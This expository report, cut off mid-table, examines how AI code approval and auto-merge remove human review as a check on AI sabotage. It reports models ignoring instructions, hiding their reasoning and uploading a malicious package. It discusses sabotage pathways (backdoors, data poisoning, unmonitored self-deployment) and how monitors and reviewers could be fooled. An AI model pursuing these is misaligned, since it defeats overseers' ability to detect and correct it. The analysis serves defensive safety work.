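# Automated code merging and deployment, and the loss of human review as a check on AI sabotage

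## How a software change reaches production and where people check it

In code review, someone or something other than the author reads a proposed software change before it joins a team's shared codebase. For most of the past two decades, the reviewer was a colleague. AI systems now write much of the code at many companies, including AI developers, and since autumn 2026 they can also approve it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an approval from the code-hosting site's AI reviewer can count toward the number a project requires. Two months later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Ship. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes how a change can now go from proposal to merged code without human involvement. The code at AI companies includes the programs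 that train, test and monitor models. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use an ordinary coding task to damage those programs. Human review was one safeguard against such sabotage, and the question is how much the risk grows without it.

### From an edit to running software

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general route a software change takes to production, though the details vary a good deal between companies. It starts with a task, often a short note about a bug to fix or a feature to add. The change's author makes a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code alone, and edits the files there. The author used to be a programmer but may now be a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction.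 In that case, the human contribution to this stage can be a single sentence of instruction.

Next, the author opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for others to check before it joins the shared codebase. It has a title, a description of the change's purpose, and a "diff". Reviewers mostly read the diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

Next comes continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of every proposed change. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with what the test's writer expected. Until recently, if GitHub's own agent, Copilot, had written the change, a person had to press a button before the tests would start, because a test run may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub made this step optional in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), so maintainers who want faster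 results and accept the risk can now skip it.

Reviewers then read the diff, comment on particular lines, and approve the change, reject it, or ask for revisions. After a revision request, the author updates the same pull request and the reviewers look again. An AI reviewer is an AI system that comments on proposed changes, approves them, or blocks them. It can work alongside a human reviewer or in place of one.

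Merging makes the change part of the shared codebase. Teams usually set conditions for a merge, such as one approval and a full set of passed tests. Auto-merge completes the merge without further human action once those conditions hold. GitHub made this feature generally available in February 2021, before today's coding agents existed (*Pull request auto-merge is now generally available*, 2021). In a project that required a colleague's approval, auto-merge saved a click, but a person still had to review the change. If an AI reviewer's approval meets the condition, a change can go through without any person having read it, under the same auto-merge setting and possibly the same written rule.

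After the merge, a build system turns the source code into a runnable program, and deployment puts that program into use. Continuous deployment releases merged changes to running systems automatically. In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on security and reliability, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues recommend automating nearly all of these steps, partly for security. An engineer who builds the program by hand can include code that nobody reviewed, by accident or on purpose, and a locked-down build system prevents this. Automating the later stages was therefore itself a defence against insiders. It guarantees that the running program matches the merged source, but this gives much less protection if nobody read that source.

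### What review was for

According to Kamalı and colleagues, programmers from the 1940s to the 1960s asked a colleague for help when they got stuck, but had no approval step. Formal review began with Fagan's 1976 paper on code inspections at IBM. In an inspection, a small group with fixed roles met in a room under a trained moderator and went through the code with a checklist. The code could not move to the next stage until someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases. They were also slow. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), they took up to three percent of a project's total effort.

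Meetings were the first part of code review to disappear. Votta found in the 1990s that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, which made it hard to justify bringing them together afterwards. Open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, whose contributors lived far apart, reviewed changes by mailing list. Google built an internal web tool for review in 2006, and GitHub's launch in 2008 made the pull request popular. By the time *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed some nine million reviewed changes at Google, the practice had become light. More than three-quarters of the changes had a single reviewer, the median change touched 24 lines, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

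People usually say they review code to find defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli confirmed that this was the main motive among teams at Microsoft, but they also found that reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. The early employee who introduced review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was originally to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of the code, so the knowledge would stay when somebody left.

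Review's other purpose is to make someone responsible for each change, and this purpose bears most directly on sabotage. Google requires the owners of a system to approve changes to it, and Sadowski and colleagues found that its developers expect review to provide gatekeeping, along with education, the upkeep of norms and the prevention of accidents. An approval means that a named person has accepted the change and can answer for it later. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which analyses what programmers write publicly about review, quotes one who wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it".

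Code review's modest record of catching defects has encouraged some people to drop human reviewers. *The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, and cites a conclusion by Czerwonka and colleagues that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. This argument may well hold for bugs, but a count of bugs found leaves out any deterrent effect that reviewers have on people who might attempt sabotage.

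### The second person as an obstacle

Spradlin and colleagues call code review a form of "multi-party authorization", meaning that no individual can submit a change alone. They are concerned with insider risk, which Google defined in a May 2024 description of its deployment checks as the potential for an employee to misuse knowledge or access, or for an outsider to do so with an employee's stolen credentials. Google therefore requires at least one engineer other than the author to approve most of its source code.

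Under code review, a lone insider has to write a harmful change that a colleague will accept, and the colleague may know the code well and can ask awkward questions. That takes work, and a failed attempt leaves a record with the insider's name on it, so presumably some people never try. Spradlin and colleagues claim only that review "increases the cost for attacks and the chance of detection", and they say it gives no protection against two insiders working together. Review also has to be compulsory, and the reviewer has to understand the change.

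Only part of this carries over to an AI author. Writing a change with extra care probably takes a model less effort than it takes an employee, and a model has no career to lose, though its developer might retrain or withdraw it after a failed attempt. The difference between AI and human authors seems larger for collusion, because if one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, it is not obvious that two parties have agreed to anything.

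Sabotage, in the sense that matters for this question, is a deliberate act by an AI system that harms the work or systems it was trusted with. An honest bug can do as much damage, but nobody aimed it. An outside attacker does aim, but has no trusted place in the process and must first get in, for instance by stealing an account or by tricking a coding agent into following planted instructions. (A tricked agent serves the attacker's ends, so the case belongs with outside attacks even though the agent wrote the code.)

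All of these can produce the same diff, so Spradlin and colleagues plan their defences without regard to whether an insider means harm. That is sensible for someone building a pipeline, but intent matters a lot for estimating risk. Many ordinary bugs happen to fall where a test or a reader will notice them, whereas a saboteur has some choice about where to put a flaw. The rate at which reviewers catch ordinary bugs is therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how well they catch sabotage.

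Sabotage is subtle when a change does its stated job and passes its tests but also does something harmful. For example, a change that makes search faster might also add a backdoor, a hidden feature that gives someone unapproved access or influence later, or make a monitoring program record slightly less than it should. Tests cover the behaviour their writers thought to specify, which seldom includes harmful side effects. A person reading the code might still question why a line is there.

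### Four states of the human check

"A person approves every change" can describe several different situations, and they offer very different protection.

Independent review means that someone who neither wrote a change nor instructed the AI that wrote it reads the change before it is merged. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, an approval from the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so someone else must also approve the change.

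Often the person who instructed the agent is the only one who reviews its change. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, who found that most of the agent-written pull requests in their 2025 sample from GitHub were each reviewed and fixed by one developer working alone. Such a review gives no protection against a dishonest employee, since the employee and the agent act as one party. It is more useful against a misaligned agent, because the reviewer is then a second party and knows what the change was for, which other reviewers often don't. But this person wants the task done and may check mainly whether the change does what they asked, and subtle sabotage passes that check by definition. Researchers also have not settled whether to count this arrangement as independent review. In Agarwal and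 colleagues' data, the rate of independent review was higher for agents' changes than for humans' when the developer who invoked the agent counted as a reviewer, and lower when that developer counted as the author.

Even before AI, some reviewers approved changes without properly examining them. Researchers call this the "LGTM smell", after programmers' abbreviation for "looks good to me". Kamalı and colleagues trace it to overloaded reviewers and poorly described pull requests. They cite a study of five large projects in which reviewers left no comment on 64.7% of pull requests. Some of those reviewers may have read the change, since a small, clean one may need no remark, but the same study found the smell 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments. Reviewers are more tempted to skip the examination when there is more code to review. Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude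 Code* (2026) that customers said many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". A project's list of approvals doesn't show how carefully reviewers read each change, so anyone auditing it will tend to overestimate how much people read.

The remaining state, which arrived quickly, has no human step between the agent's work and the merge. In April 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's review tool did not approve pull requests and that the company meant it to support human reviewers. By November, Anthropic was offering approvals too. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, the company reasoned that human approval is easy to keep up with when people write every line, but that its own Claude Code team no longer works that way. As safeguards, GitHub leaves AI approval off by default and lets administrators restrict it to chosen files,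 and Anthropic advises teams to begin in a mode that only observes. A team can still end up without a human step without quite deciding to. An Anthropic course on AI in code review warns that requiring a certain number of approvals is not enough to keep author and approver separate, because GitHub can count a bot's approval, so the rule has to require approval from a person.

### One change to a training-data filter

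Language models learn from large collections of text, and a filter selects which documents go in. Suppose the filter has been discarding useful technical manuals and an engineer at an AI company wants that fixed. A sabotaged fix would keep the manuals but also admit or remove some other kind of text that affects how the next model behaves. Nothing would crash, and any effect would appear in the trained model, perhaps weeks later, when few people would think to check the filter.

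| Stage | Older pipeline | Automated pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An engineer writes the code and reads it over | An engineer types a request and a coding agent writes the code |
| Tests | Start automatically | Start automatically |
| Review | A colleague who looks after the filter reads the diff | An AI reviewer reads the diff and an agent repairs what it flags |
| Merge | The engineer merges after the colleague's approval | An AI approval meets the rule and auto-merge acts |
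| Use in training | A colleague reads the settings change that switches training to the new filter | The next training run picks up the latest version |
| Points at which a person reads | Three: two for the code, one for the settings | None |

The table's older column idealises past practice. In its 2024 description, Google says that the iterative development of machine-learning code is poorly suited to human review before deployment, and that it uses other controls to compensate. Spradlin and colleagues add that even organisations that keep their settings under version control seldom check them as strictly as code. A real data filter may never have been read by three people, in which case automating its pipeline would remove less human review than the table suggests.

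The automated column doesn't have to end at none, either. Claude Ship approves changes under a plain-language policy that the team writes, and the team can list kinds of change that always go to a person. Adding a line about the data filter would bring the count back to one, but someone has to realise in advance that routine data-cleaning code belongs with the sensitive systems. The policy is stored in the same repository as the code, so the team also has to decide who reviews changes to the policy. Google treats changes to its own deployment policies as code changes, which require review.

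## Threat analyses: what a misaligned model could gain from unreviewed changes

Much of the public analysis of AI sabotage inside AI companies comes from Anthropic, which has published a series of reports on it since October 2025. Anthropic (2026) explains in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that it could not easily rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

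According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the danger depends partly on how closely people check a model's work. The company considers serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work. It considers such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight, as a senior engineer might, though this depends on the models' goals and on how well the company monitors them. The two cases differ in the models' ability as well as in the amount of review, so they don't show how much difference review makes by itself.

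Anthropic has also changed its definition of the threat. In February the definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, excludes innocent mistakes but still counts unintended side effects of a misaligned action, such as a security hole left by a model that bypassed a security rule to finish a task. The company's ratings therefore cover somewhat more than deliberate sabotage.

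### Four pathways through merged code

The April update concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was then offering only to selected customers. It describes six "pathways", each ending in an outcome that would make a later catastrophe more likely. Two have less to do with merging: deliberately doing poor safety research across many tasks, and copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. The other four involve the company's code more directly.

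For each pathway, Anthropic asks whether the model would attempt it and whether the attempt would succeed. It grades every reason for reassurance as weak or moderate.

| Pathway | The model is unlikely to try | Monitoring and review | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Researchers' limited trust in the model's work: weak |
| Backdoors that help later models | Moderate | Moderate | Other security tools: moderate |
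| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Weak | Better safeguards in future: weak |
| Lasting unauthorised deployment | Weak for starting one, moderate for using it harmfully | Weak | Staff noticing the computing use: weak |

**Undermining safety research.** A misaligned model might be able to undermine safety research with a few well-chosen changes to the code that runs experiments and evaluates models, such as a bug that reverses the result of an important experiment. A wrong result can outlast the bug because researchers build on it. If they conclude that a safeguard works when it doesn't, they may stop looking for a better one.

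To catch sabotage, Anthropic relies on the people who use the agents, automatic monitoring of agents' sessions, and checks of pull requests. It thinks it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. But research code reaches the main shared codebase less consistently than infrastructure code, so the pull-request checks cover less of it. Anthropic also expects monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, and much of research is this kind of work.

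**Backdoors that help later models.** A misaligned model could insert a backdoor into infrastructure code, such as the programs that control access or keep computing clusters apart. The backdoor could remain there for months before a model used it, and that model could be a later one.

Anthropic argues that a useful backdoor would be hard to write, because it would have to add a lot to the systems' existing vulnerabilities and be much easier for later models to find than for staff. Later models that could find it only because they were far more capable than staff probably wouldn't need it, so a backdoor would make much difference only in a fairly narrow range of cases. This seems right for backdoors that take skill to find. But a later model might also recognise a backdoor because its training resembled that of the model that wrote it, in which case it would not need to be especially capable.

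The safeguards are stronger on this pathway. Security-relevant code gets more consistent review than early research code, automated tests check rules such as which machines may exchange traffic, and limits on network traffic would still apply if a backdoor got through. Anthropic also staged opportunities for the model to tamper with important internal code and did not see competent, consistently subtle attempts.

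**Poisoned training data.** Anthropic uses its models to generate training data, so the relevant code includes the programs that produce data and the filters that select it. To pass a hidden goal to its successor, a model would have to add enough data to change the successor's behaviour, while keeping each example inconspicuous and the total amount of suspicious data too small to notice. Anthropic considers this delicate and says it has seen essentially no signs of a motive for it. Making a successor misbehave only in particular circumstances would be easier, although making that misbehaviour harmful might still be difficult.

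Poisoning a successor model's training would have a lasting effect because the result would be in the trained model, which might then write code and data for the next model. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much of its training data, and its staff spot-check the data. It also expects better audits to exist by the time a poisoned successor is ready for use. Anthropic rates all of these safeguards as weak.

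**A lasting unauthorised deployment.** In this pathway, the model starts a copy of itself on the company's own computers, with fewer safeguards, and the copy keeps running unmonitored. The relevant code launches jobs, grants permissions, and records what is running. Anthropic is least confident about this pathway. It thinks a model might start such a copy for a mundane reason, such as getting round a permission or a usage limit, and notes that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. The defences are the monitoring already described and the scarcity of AI chips, which gives many employees a reason to look into unexplained use. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also had this risk examined, joining Anthropic in the pilot assessment behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose.

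### How much repeated attempts help the defender

Anthropic says that catching even a low percentage of attempts to undermine research or insert backdoors would probably be enough, since one discovery would set off a search for others. That depends on the number of attempts. If a check catches each attempt independently with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 10%, that chance is about 88% for 20 attempts but only 10% for a single attempt.

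Anthropic also argues that a model would struggle to make exactly one attempt, because many copies of it work at once and can't easily coordinate. If there are *n* good opportunities and the model acts on each with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one attempt is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). This chance is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, but even then it falls towards 37% as *n* grows, leaving about a 63% chance of either no attempt or more than one.

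The 63% figure is less reassuring than it looks because, for large *n*, it combines about 37% with no attempt and about 26% with several. If there is no attempt, no harm happens, but the company also learns nothing. Only several attempts give it extra chances to discover the problem.

An agent that misbehaves in its daily work has to get past the monitors every day, whereas a flaw in merged code has to get past review only once and then takes effect whenever the program runs. But the flaw also stays in the codebase with a record of its origin, so a colleague or a better scanning tool may find it a year later. Review before merging therefore matters most for code that can do irreversible harm before anyone has a reason to look at it again.

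### A filter, a scorer and an alert

An unreviewed change can have very different consequences in three small programs at an AI company: the training-data filter from the earlier example, an evaluation scorer that marks a model's answers in a test, and a monitoring alert that notifies staff when an agent does something suspicious.

| | Training-data filter | Evaluation scorer | Monitoring alert |
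|---|---|---|---|
| What would fail silently | The next model learns from the wrong mix of text | A model gets a mark it didn't earn | An agent misbehaves and nobody hears about it |
| Who might notice | Someone who samples the data, or an auditor who tests the finished model | A researcher who reads the answers or measures the same thing another way | Someone who tests the alert, or who comes across the misbehaviour by chance |
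| Whether undoing the code undoes the harm | No, the trained model keeps what it learned | Partly, because staff can recompute marks from saved answers but may already have acted on them | Only from then on, unless logs allow staff to search past activity |

Damage from the filter is the hardest of the three to reverse, because fixing the filter takes minutes but fixing the model might take another training run. A broken scorer is easier to fix if the company kept the answers, but some decisions based on the scores are harder to reverse, particularly releasing a model or giving it more access.

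The argument that catching a few attempts is enough assumes that someone hears about the ones the monitors catch. A broken alert therefore weakens the defence against every other pathway, although it does no damage if no agent misbehaves. A week without alerts looks the same whether the alert works or not. Any list of changes that a person must still read should include changes to the scorer and the alert, as well as to the filter.

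### The ratings and METR's objections

Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen over the series. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in summer 2025. The rating was "very low but not negligible" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April.

The April rating rose even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet. The model was much more capable than its predecessors, and staff let it work with less supervision. It also sometimes ignored instructions to get past a technical obstacle. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs (two in a million). But a company that uses a model heavily generates many millions of outputs,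 and the figure includes only concealment that the monitoring detected. Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

In August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic later wrote that it was most concerned by one in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Because the model attacked an outside target rather than inserting a subtle flaw in Anthropic's own code, the incident is stronger evidence of what a model might be willing to do than of what a reviewer would miss.

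These ratings depend heavily on the judgement that the models are unlikely to try. If an attempt is very unlikely, removing human review adds very little to the overall risk, even if most attempts would then succeed. If the judgement is wrong, review matters a great deal. Anthropic holds this judgement with "moderate confidence". One reason for doubt is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic replies that its assessment drew extensively on real internal work, where the model was not being tested. That reply seems good for common situations but weaker for the rare circumstances in which Anthropic itself thinks misbehaviour might appear.

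METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR access to unredacted versions, which makes its opinion more useful than that of most outsiders. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but METR wanted more analysis in some places.

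METR was harsher about another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the section does not adequately support this claim. The objection doesn't apply directly to the sabotage rating, but both parts of the report depend on claims about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do, so a reader who accepts METR's criticism has some reason to be careful with the sabotage argument too.

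METR also tested the defences by having a researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks current models would find this very hard. A model does its planning in text that monitors can read, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The result therefore supports Anthropic's view that its models can't yet defeat the monitoring, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitors themselves are robust.

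### Failures that need no bad intent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets the model's goals aside and examines how a company's checks could fail even if every part worked as intended. It calls the resulting state "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper applies safety engineering methods to an imaginary AI company that has monitoring, restricted access and human review before merging.

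System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats a company's published safety policies as a plan and looks for what the plan leaves out. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the plans. For instance, published documents describe how companies enforce rules about access, permitted commands and restricted execution, but they don't name anyone responsible for writing those rules and keeping them up to date. Code review is the only later check on gradual changes to the rules, and it evaluates changes individually without considering their combined effect.

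Suppose a company grants its agents forty exceptions to an access rule over a year. A reviewer may have been right to approve each one, but nobody decided that agents should have the combined access. Bringing back human review of every pull request wouldn't fix this. Somebody would also have to examine the accumulated permissions from time to time. An AI reviewer could in principle read the whole history of changes, which few people would have time to do, but only if a team assigned it that task.

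Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who can give orders to whom, then identifies how an order could make matters worse or arrive too late. In the imaginary company, safety staff oversee engineers and agents, who both change the codebase. In one failure that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the order to shut down an agent comes after it has done its damage. The staff might have known about the problem but needed several approvals to act, or the warning might have been waiting in a queue.

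Automatic merging makes this kind of delay riskier. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, so, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, a warning may arrive after the change is already in the codebase. They also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough given how fast agents act. When changes typically spent a few hours in review, as at Google, a warning that took half an hour would often have arrived before the merge. The wait for a colleague's review was an unintended safety buffer, and a team that merges within minutes loses it. Anthropic hopes it can reverse most harm if it catches a problem quickly. That seems reasonable for a research script, but less so if a training run has already started with the new code.

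The last method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), looks for trouble that builds up through ordinary work. Carlucci and colleagues divide the company's process into six activities and find that the decision to merge is where the most varied information meets: the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and the monitor's score, if it arrives in time. They describe four ways in which the checks could decay:

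- Several controls loosen together, because the same pressure for speed acts on all of them.
- The company upgrades to a new model while its monitors still fit the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the tests and documentation, so an agent's habitual errors become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and then tend to confirm the explanation when they should be judging the code independently.

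The explanation's effect on reviewers is called anchoring, and Carlucci and colleagues say it affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. If so, human review already offered less protection than it seemed to. Hiding the explanation wouldn't clearly help, because a reviewer who doesn't know a change's purpose can't notice that it also does something else. Anthropic's automatic reviewer checks for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects. A reviewer could perhaps avoid anchoring and still catch these mismatches by reading the code before the explanation.

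The study suggests how controls could drift, but it can't show whether they are drifting at any real developer, because it reconstructed a generic company from public documents and observed no one at work. Language models proposed some of the failure scenarios, and the study acknowledges that other analysts would have produced a different set. It does not rank its findings by likelihood or severity, for lack of data. A more basic limit for studying sabotage is that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. It can describe how a company's defences might weaken, but it does not model an agent that deliberately exploits the weakness.

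### Does less review make sabotage easier?

Anthropic's case for low risk relies on what its models can't yet do. In April it wrote that a model would probably need to be highly skilled at subversion to plant important backdoors without raising alarms. But the skill required depends on how changes are checked. A flaw that only has to pass the tests may not need to be as ingenious as one that has to deceive a colleague who knows the system. On this argument, dropping human review makes a model capable of serious sabotage sooner, even if the model itself doesn't improve.

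One safeguard in the April update is that no critical part of the research process depends on Claude's work without human review, checks of important results, or similar precautions. Anthropic expects this safeguard to weaken as its models become more reliable, because people will trust them more. Progress that makes a model better at subtle work would then also lead people to check that work less.

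AI reviewers can make sabotage harder. They read every change, don't get tired, and don't approve a change because a colleague is waiting. Many human reviews were skims, so it is often fair to compare an AI reviewer with a person who barely looked. Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried person catches 20% of sabotaged changes, an AI reviewer catches 60%, and their misses are independent. The person alone would miss 80%, the AI reviewer alone 40%, and the two together 32%. Replacing hurried reviewers with the AI would therefore halve a team's misses, but dropping the people from a team that already had both would increase its misses by a quarter. Writers who disagree about the effect of removing human review may simply be assuming different starting points.

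Being able to choose where to put a flaw probably helps a saboteur more against an AI reviewer than against human reviewers, though only experiments can measure actual catch rates. Different people miss different things, and it is hard to predict who will read a change or how carefully. Copies of one AI reviewer probably share most of their blind spots, so a kind of flaw that gets past one copy will often get past the others.

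It also matters which model does the reviewing. In April, Anthropic's automatic reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the more capable Mythos Preview was writing code. An older model may not understand everything that a newer one writes. Using the newer model for both jobs would remove the difference in skill, but if that model were misaligned, the reviewer would have the same misalignment as the author. A model from another developer would partly avoid both problems, provided the company was willing to show its code to a competitor.

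Anthropic's argument about monitoring doesn't fully apply to review, either. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would struggle to defeat the monitors partly because it has little information about them and gets no feedback from them. But an AI reviewer in an automated pipeline tells the agent what is wrong with a change, and the agent revises the change and resubmits it. This feedback is very useful for fixing unintentional bugs, but a misaligned agent could also use it to learn what the reviewer objects to, although investigators could examine a log of the rejected versions.

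The reply is most convincing for AI monitoring of the agent's reasoning and actions, because METR's researcher succeeded only with plans that the monitors couldn't see. That advantage may shrink, because Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview seems more reliable than earlier models at keeping its real considerations out of its written reasoning. If that continues, reviewers will have to rely more on the code itself.

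## Repository studies: how much human review AI-written changes receive

Dropping human review removes little protection if people were already hardly reviewing. Researchers have tried to measure how much people review by collecting pull requests from GitHub, and two of the main results seem to contradict each other. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or only AI review. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that by early 2026 only about 12% of agents' merged changes went without human review, slightly less than the rate for human-written changes.

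### How researchers recognise an agent's work

GitHub records which account opened a pull request, but that doesn't establish who or what wrote the code. Most of the studies rely on AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests with labels for five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The studies mostly use data from its popular projects, where the agents' pull requests date from roughly the first seven months of 2025.

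Agarwal and colleagues built their own collection by sampling 3,000 public projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests. They retrieved the full histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. They counted a pull request as an agent's if its branch name, the account that opened it, or the details of its first commit (a saved set of edits) matched a known tool. They counted all other pull requests as human, except those from other bots.

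Rules like these miss agents that leave no signature. Duma and colleagues found that about one in six of the pull requests AIDev labeled as human-written had come from automated agents. They removed these 1,044 pull requests from the comparison group, which left 5,574.

The error can be much larger inside a company. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agents' sessions at the financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. Of 786 merged pull requests, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent. Another 428 came from Manji's own account with no such sign. He had transcripts covering the period of 342 of these, and agents had opened at least 330 of those 342. Explicit signs alone would suggest that agents were involved in 29% of the company's merged pull requests, but Manji estimates 84%.

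Reviews are also hard to count. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, so they miss anyone who reads the code and approves it without commenting. They count a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review because they couldn't reliably separate such remarks from substantive ones. Agarwal and colleagues look at who took part in a pull request's discussion, which is also weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

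### What the 84% contains

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. They found no recorded review of any kind on 20,621, or 61.4%. AI reviewers alone had handled another 7,625, and the two groups together make up the 84%. (The 61.4% has already started to circulate as the share without recorded *human* review, for instance in Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), *Who Finishes the Job?*, but that share is the 84%.)

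People had left some trace on the remaining 5,350 pull requests. Of the 12,975 pull requests with any review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, 10.1% only human reviewers, and 31.1% both. The 31.1% figure comes from the paper's raw counts. Its text gives 40.34%, which would bring the total to 109%.

The finding that 84% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human participation isn't good evidence that reviewers are more lenient towards AI. Duma and colleagues found that in projects with both human and AI authors, 69.9% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human participation, compared with 69.2% of people's. In the other projects, the agents' figure was about 90%. Much of the 84% therefore seems to come from how particular projects work.

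People took part differently in reviews of human-written and agent-written pull requests. In projects with both human and agent authors, people reviewed without AI help in 25.2% of the reviewed human-written pull requests but only 8.1% of the reviewed agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing check may have looked only at the check. People therefore probably inspected agents' code somewhat less than human-written code, even where overall participation rates match.

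The 84% also includes pull requests that nobody merged, which can't do harm. Studies of merged changes still find few signs of review in the 2025 data. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written pull requests, or 22%. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand. In 79.1% of them, they saw neither a revision in response to a reviewer's feedback nor edits by a reviewer, and another 5.5% left too little evidence to classify. A change that needed no revision would fall into the 79.1% even if a colleague had read it closely.

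The average amount of human review across agents also depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had visibly shaped 29 of 49 merged changes by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by Codex.

### The recovery in public projects

Agarwal and colleagues' data run about seven months past the end of AIDev's and show human review of agent-written changes becoming more common. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026, that had fallen to roughly 12%, while the share for human-written changes had stayed at about 14%. The share of projects that merged every agent-written change without review fell from 34% to 13%. The median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, compared with about eight hours for human-written changes.

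The fall to 12% is a pooled rate, which counts every merged change equally, so a few busy projects can dominate it. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated a rate for each project and averaged those over the whole period, which gave 34.5% without human review for agents and 30.5% for people. The median project merged almost nothing without review in any month. These measures can differ widely. For example, if one project merges 900 changes without review and nine others merge ten each after review, the pooled rate without review is 91%, the average project's rate is 10%, and the median is zero. The pooled rate is probably the most useful of these for estimating how many chances a misaligned model would have, since every merged change is a possible opportunity.

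Teams also seem to choose which of the agents' changes to review. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of refactors (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes varied much less, from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams decide what to review by perceived risk. That makes sense for honest mistakes, because a poor test seldom breaks a product, but a test that no longer checks what it should weakens a safeguard for every later change. If AI companies review the code that tests their models as rarely, sabotage of that code could matter more than a flaw in the product.

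A fall in unreviewed changes is not the same as a rise in independent review. Averaged across projects, people took part in the review of merged changes as follows:

| Who took part | Agents' changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
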